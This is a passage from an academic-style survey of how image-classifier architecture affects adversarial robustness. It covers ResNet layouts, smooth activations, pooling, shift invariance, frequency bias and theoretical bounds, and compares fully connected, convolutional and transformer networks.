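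Robust accuracy varied by about 6 points among networks with about 20 million weights, and some of these were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half as many weights as the standard design, which ranked 45th. The top five all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it, but removing it lowered robust accuracy by 2 points.

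The gains from scaling up the improved layout shrank quickly. Accuracy under PGD was 50.90% with 1.07 million weights, 54.07% with 4.27 million and 55.35% with 68 million.

The new layout helps less against stronger attacks. With ordinary adversarial training and networks of nearly equal size (66 and 68 million weights), it improved accuracy over the standard layout by 2.3 points under PGD, but by only 0.85 points under AutoAttack, from 49.18% to 50.03%. With TRADES, the gain under AutoAttack was 1.6 points. Adding 500,000 training images, with a training method designed to use them, raised the standard layout's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.18% to 60.96%.

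Huang and colleagues explain the result with a bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a network whose layers have widths $h_0,\dots,h_n$ and random Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in layer $j$, the expected constant satisfies

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j .$$

The bound grows with width only if $\sigma_j$ stays fixed. A common initialisation for ReLU networks sets $\sigma_j=\sqrt{2/h_{j-1}}$, which makes each factor $2\sqrt2$ at any width, as long as neighbouring layers are equally wide. The bound also treats every layer alike, so it doesn't explain why the last stage should differ from the others. The measurements are more informative than the bound, because they show that narrowing the last stage lowered the sensitivity of the whole network, while narrowing the first stage lowered only that stage's sensitivity.

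Later studies broadly agree about the layout. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained networks with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings on CIFAR-10, and found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones that needed the same computation. It recommends twice as many blocks in each of the first two stages as in the last. *RobArch* (2023) got its best results from a four-stage ResNet with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in successive stages, while networks with five or six stages were significantly less robust.

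### Rebuilding a ResNet-50 without making it larger

In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues combined several such changes in a ResNet-50 for ImageNet while keeping its size at about 26 million weights. They trained each version three times with a fast one-step method. The table shows accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at 4/255 as the changes accumulate.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
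|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| Deeper and narrower, with a very short last stage | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| Slower reduction of resolution at the input | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| SiLU in place of ReLU | 62.02% | 39.65% |

A squeeze-and-excitation block lets the network strengthen or weaken whole feature maps depending on the image. Earlier researchers reported that such blocks reduce robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues traced this to one setting, the factor by which the block compresses its input. Robustness fell as they increased this factor, and when the factor exceeded 32, the network was less robust than one without the blocks.

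The input layer matters in comparisons with transformers, which begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Giving the standard ResNet-50 an input layer with non-overlapping 4 × 4 patches raised its accuracy under PGD from 30.59% to 31.68%. Letting the patches overlap as much as possible raised it to 33.20%, about the same accuracy as with a convolutional input layer that reduces resolution more slowly. The overlap therefore accounted for more of the gain than the switch to patches.

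When Peng and colleagues trained both networks from scratch with multi-step adversarial training, the rebuilt network reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 34.96% for the standard one. It also beat a standard wide ResNet with 127 million weights, which reached 42.00%. The rebuilt network's clean accuracy was higher too, at 70.17% against 63.87%, but this explains only part of the improvement. If attacks on correctly classified images had succeeded as often as they did on the standard network, its robust accuracy would have been about 38.4%.

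This gain is the best reason to distrust comparisons that use a plain ResNet-50 to represent all CNNs. A transformer could beat the ResNet-50 by 9 points on ImageNet and still be no better than a carefully designed CNN of the same size.

### Why smooth activations help

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 where its input passes zero. Smooth alternatives such as SiLU, defined as $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$, change slope gradually. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, replaced ReLU with SiLU in a ResNet-50 and trained it on ImageNet with one-step attacks at 4/255. Accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

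One experiment tested why replacing ReLU with a smooth function improves robustness. ReLU was kept in the network, but the slope of a smooth function was used when computing gradients during training. Using this slope only to generate the training attacks raised robust accuracy to 34.5%, using it only to update the weights gave 35.8%, and using it for both gave 36.9%. Replacing ReLU with the same smooth function in the network itself gave 38.7%.

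The first three variants still produced ordinary ReLU networks, so much of the benefit comes from better training rather than from a smoother classifier. Training for twice as long without smooth gradients reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since smooth activations give the attacker better gradients too.

The gain depends on the training recipe. Peng and colleagues measured 3.5 points for the same replacement in a ResNet-50, compared with the 9.3 that Xie and colleagues reported. Versions of ReLU and SiLU with learnable parameters did no better than the simple ones on ImageNet. Reducing the number of activations per block, as some newer CNNs do, lowered accuracy under PGD to as little as 24.84%. Transformers commonly use GELU, another smooth function, so researchers who compare one with a ReLU-based ResNet can mistake the effect of the activation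 function for that of self-attention.

### Feature maps and pooling

A standard ResNet-18 reduces a 32 × 32 image to feature maps of 4 × 4 values, then averages each map into a single number for the classifier. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, argue that averaging over a larger map cancels more of the disturbance. Suppose an input perturbation changes the $HW$ values of a map by independent random amounts between $a$ and $b$, with mean zero. The probability that their average changes by at least $\gamma$ is then at most

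$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\right),$$

which falls as the map grows. With max-pooling, a larger map makes things worse, because the largest of many random disturbances tends to increase with their number.

The argument applies better to random noise than to adversarial examples, because an attacker chooses changes that add up instead of cancelling. The experimental results are still consistent with it. Removing one reduction in resolution enlarges the final maps to 8 × 8 but requires more computation. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.72% to 49.83% with early-stopped adversarial training and from 49.71% to 51.24% with TRADES. One of the other training methods lost 0.6 points, but only without early stopping. With max-pooling, the same enlargement lowered accuracy under PGD from 53.29% to 52.87%.

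Xu and colleagues point out that wide ResNets have larger final feature maps. Some of the advantage that researchers attribute to width may therefore come from higher internal resolution.

### How many weights smoothness requires

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason why robust networks might need to be large. A model with about $n$ adjustable parameters can usually fit $n$ training labels. They prove that fitting the labels with a smooth function takes about $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, any model with $p$ parameters that fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels allows has a Lipschitz constant of at least

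$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

If the data have high dimension $d$ and are spread out like points on a sphere, a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes almost the same value nearly everywhere. The probability that it matches the random part of $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so one of them can be expected to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives the formula $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$.

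The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with this concentration property, called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. The labels must contain some noise, the weights must be bounded, and small changes in the weights must cause only limited changes in the function. The theorem doesn't otherwise depend on the architecture, so it covers fully connected networks, CNNs and transformers.

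For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072, which gives $nd \approx 154$ million. This figure isn't usable as a size requirement, because the formula leaves out constants and natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, so the effective $d$ is probably much smaller. The theorem rules out a smooth small network but doesn't imply that a larger one will be smoother, so it is compatible with the finding that wide networks are less stable unless the training penalises instability more heavily.

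### Scaling on CIFAR-10

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from more training images and more computation. Peng and colleagues report the accuracy of a wide ResNet with 267 million weights under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their figures make it possible to separate the gains from data and computation from the effect of redesigning the network.

| Training | Standard network | Redesigned network |
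|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 50.19% | 52.13% |
| With 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% |
| With 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% |

A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 generated the extra images. The 71.07% result was the best on RobustBench in 2023. It is 20.9 points above the standard network with ordinary training, and 20.5 of those points, or 98%, came from the generated images and the training on them, which used much more computation. The table doesn't show how much the images and the computation each contributed. The redesign added 1.9 points with ordinary training but only 0.4 with 50 million generated images, so its share of the gain depends on which change is made first.

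Redesign helped smaller networks more than larger ones. With 1 million generated images, a standard network with 37 million weights reached 61.66%, and its redesigned version reached 65.11%, about the same as the standard network seven times its size.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. They found that earlier record-holding models had used more computation than they needed to reach their level of robustness. Their own best model, a larger wide ResNet, raised the record for robust accuracy to 73.71%. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, although this extrapolates far beyond the models the team trained. From a small test with people, they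 estimated that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%, because some altered images no longer match their original labels.

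## Fully connected against convolutional networks

A convolutional network (CNN) is built on the assumptions that useful patterns are local and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, while a fully connected network makes neither assumption. Early results suggested that this made little difference to robustness, since Gu and Rigazio needed only about a tenth more distortion to fool a convolutional digit network than a fully connected one. But Singla, Ge and colleagues argued in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that fully connected networks are harder to fool because they lack the second assumption.

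### Shift invariance in a linear classifier

Take a classifier that computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of an image's $d$ pixel values and compares it with a threshold. Suppose it must also give an image the same label after any circular shift, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Singla and colleagues prove that this classifier can separate two classes only by their mean brightness. They measure brightness by

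$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i ,$$

which is the mean pixel value multiplied by $\sqrt d$.

The proof averages the weighted sum over all $d$ shifts of an image. Each pixel value occupies each position once, so the average is $f(w)\,f(x)$. If the sums for all the shifts fall on the same side of the threshold, their average does too. The classifier can therefore separate the classes only if every image in one class is brighter than every image in the other, so it couldn't tell a cross from a circle drawn with the same amount of ink.

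The theorem also gives the margin, the width of the gap between the two classes. If $w$ has length 1, then $f(w)$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when all the weights are the same. Equal weights therefore give the widest gap, which is the difference in $f$ between the darkest image of the brighter class and the brightest image of the darker class. Unequal weights also narrow the gap because they make the weighted sum vary from one shift to the next.

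### One dot on a grey background

The simplest example has one image in each class, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the images differ in a single pixel. A fully connected network can put all its weight on that pixel. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the dot grey, which is a change of L2 length 1. The resulting image has no dot, so a person couldn't assign it to either class.

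A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the sum of the pixels, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. In an image with $d$ pixels, an attacker can bring the white dot's sum to zero by darkening every pixel by $1/d$, a change with an L2 length of only $\sqrt d \times 1/d = 1/\sqrt d$. In a 28 × 28 image, each pixel changes by 1/784, which leaves the white dot plainly visible, and the distance to the boundary is 1/28, or about 0.036. This distance shrinks as the image grows, while the fully connected network's distance stays at 1.

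Neural networks aren't linear, so Singla and colleagues also analyse infinitely wide networks with two layers and no bias terms. In this limit, a trained network classifies a new image $z$ by its similarity to the training images, which a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel measures. For a fully connected network trained on an image $x$ and its negative $-x$, the kernel $k$ satisfies

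$$k(z,x) - k(z,-x) = 2\, z\cdot x ,$$

so the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to $x$. The convolutional network averages each filter's responses over the whole image, which makes it shift-invariant. Its kernel is the average of $k$ over all pairs of patches from the two images, and the difference becomes

$$K(z,x) - K(z,-x) = \frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big),$$

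where $q$ is the number of pixels a filter covers. The network therefore classifies $z$ by its brightness alone. Networks of ordinary width behaved in the same way when the researchers trained them on the two dots. Fooling the fully connected network took a change of about 1, and fooling the CNN took about $1/\sqrt d$.

But a shift-invariant network doesn't have to be this fragile. It could ignore every pixel between −0.5 and 0.5 and compare what remains:

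$$g(x) = \sum_i \max(x_i - 0.5,\,0) \;-\; \sum_i \max(-x_i - 0.5,\,0).$$

This is a small CNN with two filters of one pixel each, bias terms and a sum over all positions. Dimming the white dot to 0.5, a change of length 0.5, only brings $g$ to zero, a tie between the classes. To make $g$ negative, the attacker must also darken another pixel to just below −0.5, which brings the total length to about 0.71. Even the tie is fourteen times as far from the original image as the brightness classifier's boundary, which is 1/28 away. Shift invariance alone doesn't force the fragility in the example, which comes from the solution that training finds.

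### From digits to photographs

Singla and colleagues then tested whether the effect appears on real images. They measured shift invariance as consistency, the percentage of images that keep their predicted label after a random shift. In every row of the table, the less consistent networks were more robust to attack.

| Data | Less consistent networks | More consistent networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | fully connected, 16% to 21% | CNNs with circular padding and global averaging, 100% by design |
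| CIFAR-10 | sparse fully connected, 29.18%; AlexNet, 34.79% | ResNets, over 75% |
| ImageNet, published CNNs | AlexNet, 78.11% | all others, over 85% |
| ImageNet, after pretraining on a larger set | ViT-B/32, 78.06%; ViT-B/16, 83.51% | ResNet-50, 87.23%; ResNet-101, 88.31% |

The comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, used fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and CNNs with one convolutional layer. Both types had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but the fully connected networks lost less of it under both L2 and L-infinity attacks, especially at large perturbation budgets. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ResNets were much more accurate on unaltered images but less accurate under attack. The sparse fully connected network and AlexNet were less accurate than the ResNets on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but they lost accuracy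 much more slowly as the budget grew.

Fully connected networks do poorly on ImageNet, so AlexNet stands in for them. It is less shift-invariant than later CNNs, partly because it passes its feature maps to fully connected layers without first averaging them over the image. It was also clearly more robust than the others. Its lack of batch normalisation can't fully explain this, since it was also more robust than versions of VGG without batch normalisation. But AlexNet also differs from VGG in depth, accuracy and the size of its first filters (11 × 11 pixels rather than 3 × 3), and these differences could also explain the result.

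The AlexNet result also doesn't fit the trend that Rozsa and colleagues reported, in which fooling more accurate ImageNet networks generally required larger changes. Their attacks were weaker and may have overstated the change needed to fool deeper networks, so the later AlexNet result is probably more reliable.

The comparison with transformers is better controlled in two respects. All four models were pretrained on the full ImageNet-21k collection, and the two ResNets used group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. The ViTs were much more robust. Singla and colleagues conjecture that this is because a ViT has no built-in shift invariance. However, the consistency scores differ by only 4 to 10 points. A ViT also differs from a ResNet in many other ways, so a comparison of four models can't show which difference makes it more robust.

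### From fully connected to shift-invariant by degrees

Singla and colleagues avoided most of these confounders in an experiment on MNIST. They trained networks with a single layer of 1,000 filters, each the size of the 28 × 28 image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the layer is a fully connected layer with 1,000 units. Circular padding extends each edge of the image with pixels from the opposite edge, so the same filter fits in more positions. With enough padding, the filter is applied at every shift and the network becomes shift-invariant.

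| Padding (pixels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.06% | 18.08% | 15.13% | 21.67% | 29.83% | 38.40% | 71.45% | 97.80% |

The more shift-invariant networks were less robust under both norms. Every network has 784,000 filter weights, the same training data, and filters that cover the entire image, so neither network size nor small filters can explain the result. The padding experiment is therefore the best evidence in the paper that shift invariance itself reduces robustness on a real data set.

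Its main weakness is the attack, PGD with 10 steps and one random start, which the researchers also used for the other real data sets. Ten steps may not be enough to find the adversarial examples of a network whose gradients are partly masked. If padding or architecture affects masking, the attack will overstate the robustness of some networks more than others. The one-dot result doesn't have this problem, because the theory predicts the distances the attack found.

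Differences in clean accuracy only partly weaken this comparison. The fully connected networks for SVHN and CIFAR-10 misclassified more unaltered images, which lowered their robust accuracy, yet they still outperformed the convolutional networks at large perturbation budgets. But a classifier that fits its task loosely can be harder to fool for that reason alone, as the heavily penalised linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues were. This objection doesn't apply to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the two kinds of network had similar clean accuracy.

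All these networks also had standard training. Comparing their robustness at large perturbation budgets means comparing how quickly their accuracy collapses, and adversarial training could change their ranking.

### Shifts that do no harm

Training a shift-invariant network is much like training a fully connected one on every shifted copy of the data. Singla and colleagues looked for reasons this extra data could make the network less robust. One possible reason is that the shifted copies vary in many more directions than the originals. The 784 shifts of a single dot, for example, span the whole space of 28 × 28 images. Another is that the copies leave a smaller margin between the classes.

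They built two artificial data sets of signals with 2,000 values each. In the first, each class contained $n$ random signals at right angles to each other, and the shifts of even one such signal span all 2,000 dimensions. In the second, one class contained sine and cosine waves of odd frequency, and the other contained sine and cosine waves of even frequency. Shifting a wave gives a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the shifted copies add no new dimensions. The table gives the average L2 size of the changes that fooled each network.

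| Signals and network | $n = 50$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, CNN | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, CNN | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The CNN was two and a half to three and a half times easier to fool than the fully connected network on random signals, but at least twice as hard to fool on waves. Shift invariance therefore helps or hurts robustness depending on the data.

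The theorem about linear classifiers helps explain the reversal. Every wave in the data has a mean of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the classes. The CNN had to learn a nonlinear function, which was more robust than the one the fully connected network learned. Natural images presumably lie between these extremes, since their classes differ in both brightness and texture.

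Singla and colleagues used a third data set to separate the effect of margin from that of dimension. Each signal was the sum of a component of length $p$ shared by its whole class and a random component of its own. When $p$ was zero, raising the dimension $n$ from 50 to 200 lowered the fully connected network's average distance from 0.106 to 0.060. When $p$ was 0.3, which guarantees a wider margin, the distance fell only from 0.181 to 0.170. Margin was therefore a better guide to robustness than dimension. They call this conclusion tentative, and they tested it only on fully connected networks because they couldn't control the margin once shifts were included.

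### Small filters and fine detail

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, studied a different property of CNNs, their small filters. They described adversarial perturbations by their frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, where low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across the image and high frequencies are rapid alternations between neighbouring pixels. Adversarial perturbations for ordinary CNNs contain mostly high frequencies.

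Their explanation starts with linear networks, which have no activation functions. A linear network of any depth computes the same thing as a single set of weights $\beta$ applied to the image. Many choices of $\beta$ can fit the training data equally well, and the architecture influences which one training finds, an effect called implicit bias. Gunasekar and colleagues had proved in 2018 that training a fully connected linear network is biased toward a $\beta$ with a small L2 norm, whatever the network's depth. For convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the image, the bias is toward a $\beta$ made of few frequencies, and it grows with depth.

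Neither bias favours high frequencies in particular, but Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that small filters do, because a pattern confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies (the Fourier uncertainty principle). For example, a row of pixels that alternates between 1 and −1 has the highest frequency an image can hold. A filter that averages 32 neighbouring pixels removes this pattern completely, while one that averages three leaves a third of its amplitude.

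When a network applies several filters in succession, their frequency spectra multiply:

$$\hat\beta = \hat w_{L-1} \odot \cdots \odot \hat w_1 ,$$

where the hat marks a Fourier transform and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. From this the paper derives a theorem that smaller filters shift more of $\beta$'s energy to high frequencies. As a general statement this is too strong. A filter with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 blurs an image slightly, and stacking many of them blurs it heavily, which removes high frequencies. Small filters make it harder to exclude fine detail, but the training data determine whether the network uses it.

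The measurements support the weaker claim. In linear CNNs with filters from 3 × 3 to 32 × 32 pixels, trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, smaller filters gave perturbations with a larger share of high-frequency energy, and more layers widened the difference. Locally connected networks, which use small filters but learn separate weights for each position, had much less high-frequency energy in their perturbations than the CNNs, so weight sharing contributes to the effect along with filter size. The researchers found no difference between architectures on MNIST, and attribute this to the lack of useful fine detail in the digits.

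### A signal hidden in the images

In the clearest demonstration, Ortega Caro and colleagues generated a faint random pattern for each CIFAR-10 class, limited to a narrow band of frequencies, and added it to all training and test images of that class. A network that learned to use the pattern could classify nearly every image correctly. The table shows the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

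| Network | Low frequency | Medium frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 100.0% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Convolutional, filters as wide as the image | 100.0% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Locally connected | 100.0% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

The fully connected network gained nothing from the high-frequency pattern, since its accuracy was already about 41% without any pattern. It could have represented the solution, because a fully connected linear network with layers this wide can compute any linear function of the image, but training didn't find it. Depth mattered too, since a CNN with one hidden layer and small filters reached only 53.60%.

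The researchers made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, to match the small amount of fine detail in natural images. Only results in the same column are therefore directly comparable.

Nonlinear networks behaved similarly when the pattern was scattered over a random tenth of all frequencies. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 97.8% for the CNN with small filters, from 52.4% to 87.2% for the one with wide filters, and from 48.5% to 54.93% for the fully connected network. This version tests the preference for a few frequencies rather than for high ones. Still, a network that can base its answer on a pattern too faint for people to notice is an obvious target for attackers.

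Transformers fit the same account. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small vision transformers (ViTs) to about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and stopped training a ResNet-18 at about the same accuracy. Adversarial perturbations for the ViTs had more of their energy in low frequencies than those for the ResNet. A ViT still applies the same linear map to every patch, which amounts to a convolution without overlap. Giving each patch its own map shifted the perturbations further toward low frequencies.

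Attacks using 1,000 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every CIFAR-10 model, whether fully connected, convolutional or transformer. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that avoiding convolution changes the kind of perturbation that fools a network but not how susceptible the network is overall.

### Can both accounts be right?

The two papers appear to disagree about whether a fully connected network is harder to fool, but the evidence for "no difference" comes from a perturbation budget at which every network with standard training fails. Attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time on all of them, so a difference between failing at 1/255 and failing at 4/255 wouldn't be visible. Singla and colleagues tested a range of budgets, so they could have detected such a difference, but they used a hundredth as many attack steps as the other paper.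 Both findings would hold if fully connected networks needed somewhat larger changes to be fooled and still had almost no robust accuracy at 8/255.

The papers also vary different parts of the architecture. The hidden-signal experiment isolates the effect of small shared filters. Its linear CNNs end in a fully connected layer, so their output can depend on where a pattern appears. They can't be shift-invariant, because a shift-invariant linear network could use only the mean brightness of the image and would hardly reach 41% on CIFAR-10. The padding experiment isolates the effect of averaging over positions by adding shift invariance while keeping the filters as large as the image.

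The two mechanisms work at opposite ends of the frequency range. The perturbation that fools the CNN in the one-dot example darkens the whole image evenly, so it has the lowest possible frequency. On MNIST, Singla and colleagues found a difference in robustness, but Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference in frequency. A bias towards fine detail therefore can't explain the MNIST result, though both mechanisms could operate on CIFAR-10.

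High-frequency perturbations may also be smaller. As Ortega Caro and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, the perturbations that fooled it moved from low to high frequencies and shrank. But accuracy also rose during training, so the network's growing use of fine detail may not be why they shrank. A direct test would vary filter size and pooling separately and use a strong attack to find the smallest perturbation that fools each network.

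### A comparison that ranks fully connected networks last

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, got the opposite ranking. They trained 20 copies each of a fully connected network, LeNet and ResNet-50 on each data set. The fully connected network had one hidden layer of 7,500 units, which gave it about as many weights as the ResNet. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they computed the score

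$$R = \frac{1}{f(0)\,\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} f(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon ,$$

where $f(\epsilon)$ is the accuracy under FGSM at budget $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is 0.3. A score of 1 means that the attack has no effect at any budget. For the last two rows of the table, they blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 picture and trained networks to recognise either the digit or the object.

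| Data and task | Fully connected | LeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.313 | 0.521 | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.139 |
| Blended images, digit | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| Blended images, object | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.084 |

The fully connected network ranks last in every row, but FGSM is a poor basis for this comparison. FGSM works best on nearly linear models, and a network with one hidden layer is probably closer to linear than one with 50 layers. The attack is therefore likely to get closer to the worst case for the fully connected network than for the 50-layer one.

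The CIFAR-10 scores show signs of this problem. ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of about 80%, so it would have scored about 0.125 if its accuracy had dropped to 10%, the level of random guessing, at every budget above zero. Its actual score was only slightly higher, at 0.139. FGSM may simply have disrupted the images without finding the changes that reliably fool the network, and a multi-step attack would probably have brought ResNet-50's accuracy close to zero. The fully connected network scored 0.034. A network whose accuracy fell to zero at the smallest budget tested, 0.0125, would score about 0.02, so the fully connected network's accuracy must have collapsed at very small budgets.

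The fully connected network and LeNet also trained for longer than ResNet-50 (300 epochs against 125) and with a lower initial learning rate (0.01 against 0.1). Training length can change a result considerably. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected network's score fell from 0.087 after one epoch to 0.034 at the end. But training length doesn't explain the MNIST ranking, because the fully connected network's score there rose from 0.272 to 0.313 and stayed below LeNet's throughout.

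The two groups' MNIST results may also differ because they tested different CNNs. LeNet ends in fully connected layers and has only limited shift invariance, whereas the CNNs that did badly on MNIST in the earlier comparison had one convolutional layer and complete shift invariance. The results of Singla and colleagues deserve more weight because PGD is the stronger attack, but they don't show that every CNN is less robust than a fully connected network.

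The results on blended images are a reason for caution when comparing architectures on a single data set. The fully connected network scored 0.023 when recognising the object and 0.150 when recognising the digit, although the images had the same statistics. The ratio between these two scores is larger than any between architectures on the same task.

### Adversarially trained networks on MNIST

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compares fully connected and convolutional networks under adversarial training, using a method that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. A ReLU network is linear once the state of every ReLU, zero or active, is fixed. The method first proves that most ReLUs can't change state within the perturbation budget, then searches the combinations of states for the rest. For each image, it either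 finds an adversarial example, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Both networks were trained on PGD examples with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 200 units. The other was a CNN with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 units.

| Network | Error on unaltered digits | Error under PGD | True error under the worst permitted change |
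|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| CNN | 0.96% | 4.10% | between 4.21% and 7.21% |

The solver finished on every image for the fully connected network but timed out on some for the CNN, where an average of 546 ReLUs could still change state, compared with 55 in the fully connected network. Even the upper end of the CNN's error range is below the fully connected network's error, so the CNN's robust accuracy is definitely higher.

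Much of the CNN's advantage comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. Among the digits that each network classified correctly, an attacker could fool the fully connected network on 6.0% and the CNN on between 3.3% and 6.3%. The CNN may therefore be no harder to fool on the digits it recognises. The networks have similar numbers of weights, roughly 199,000 in the fully connected network and 166,000 in the CNN, but the CNN has 4,804 ReLUs and the fully connected network has only 400.

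Tjeng and colleagues also tested networks trained to make certification easier. A fully connected network with 500 hidden units had a true error of at least 14.36%, while the same small CNN had 4.38%. The two networks had different training methods, so this gap is weaker evidence about architecture than the PGD comparison.

The adversarially trained CNN feeds its last feature maps straight into a fully connected layer, so it is not shift-invariant, unlike the networks that did badly under standard training. Its result is compatible with the idea that shift invariance reduces robustness, but it counts against a general rule that replacing convolution with full connections makes a network more robust.

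## Theory of random networks and input dimension

Experiments disagree on whether fully connected or convolutional networks are more robust, but theory suggests that the two start out almost equally vulnerable. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) studied networks at initialisation, when the weights are still random. They proved that, in almost every architecture common at the time, sensitivity to adversarial changes at this stage grows with the square root of the number of input values.

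### How the gradient grows with image size

FGSM with an L-infinity perturbation of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $\|g\|_1=\sum_i|g_i|$. A network's vulnerability to small changes therefore depends on how this sum grows with the number of input values $d$.

The simplest case is one unit that computes $w\cdot x$ and has gradient $w$. Designers usually draw its $d$ starting weights at random with variance $1/d$, which keeps the signal from growing or fading across layers. A typical weight then has size about $1/\sqrt d$, so the absolute values of the weights add up to about $\sqrt d$. In their linear explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that the typical weight doesn't shrink as $d$ rises, which would make this sum grow in proportion to $d$.

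In a deep network, the gradient for one input value is a sum over all the paths that lead from that input to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or nothing if any ReLU on the way is inactive. In the standard initialisation for ReLU networks, a unit with $k$ inputs gets weights with variance $2/k$. About half the ReLUs are active, so each connection contributes a factor of $2/k\times 1/2=1/k$ to the expected square of the gradient. Products of different paths cancel on average, which leaves

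$$\mathbb{E}\,[g_i^2] \approx \sum_{\text{paths from } i}\ \prod_{\text{units on the path}} \frac1k .$$

These terms can be summed by considering a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing one of the $k$ incoming connections at random at every unit. The probability of taking a particular path is the product of the factors $1/k$ along it. Every walk ends at some input, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to one, however many layers there are and however they are connected. The gradient therefore has an L2 length of about 1 in every such architecture. If the walk is equally likely to end at any input, each $g_i$ has size about $1/\sqrt d$, and $\|g\|_1$ is about $\sqrt d$.

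Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 images multiplies $d$ by 49 and therefore $\|g\|_1$ by 7. An attack with the same L-infinity budget then raises the loss about seven times as much. The same is true of L2 attacks if the budget grows to allow the same change per pixel, because the gradient's length stays the same while the L2 budget becomes seven times as large.

The proof assumes that each ReLU is active half the time regardless of the weights, that weights in different layers are independent, and that all inputs have the same pattern of paths to the output. The last assumption holds for fully connected networks, and for CNNs except near the edges of the image. Average pooling is an exception because its weights are fixed and too small to fit the theorem's assumptions, so it makes the gradient smaller. This advantage at initialisation need not last, since Singla and colleagues found that trained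 CNNs with global averaging were easier to fool than trained fully connected networks. The theorem also leaves out the skip connections of ResNets, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply to them. It doesn't cover self-attention either, because the mixing weights in self-attention depend on the image.

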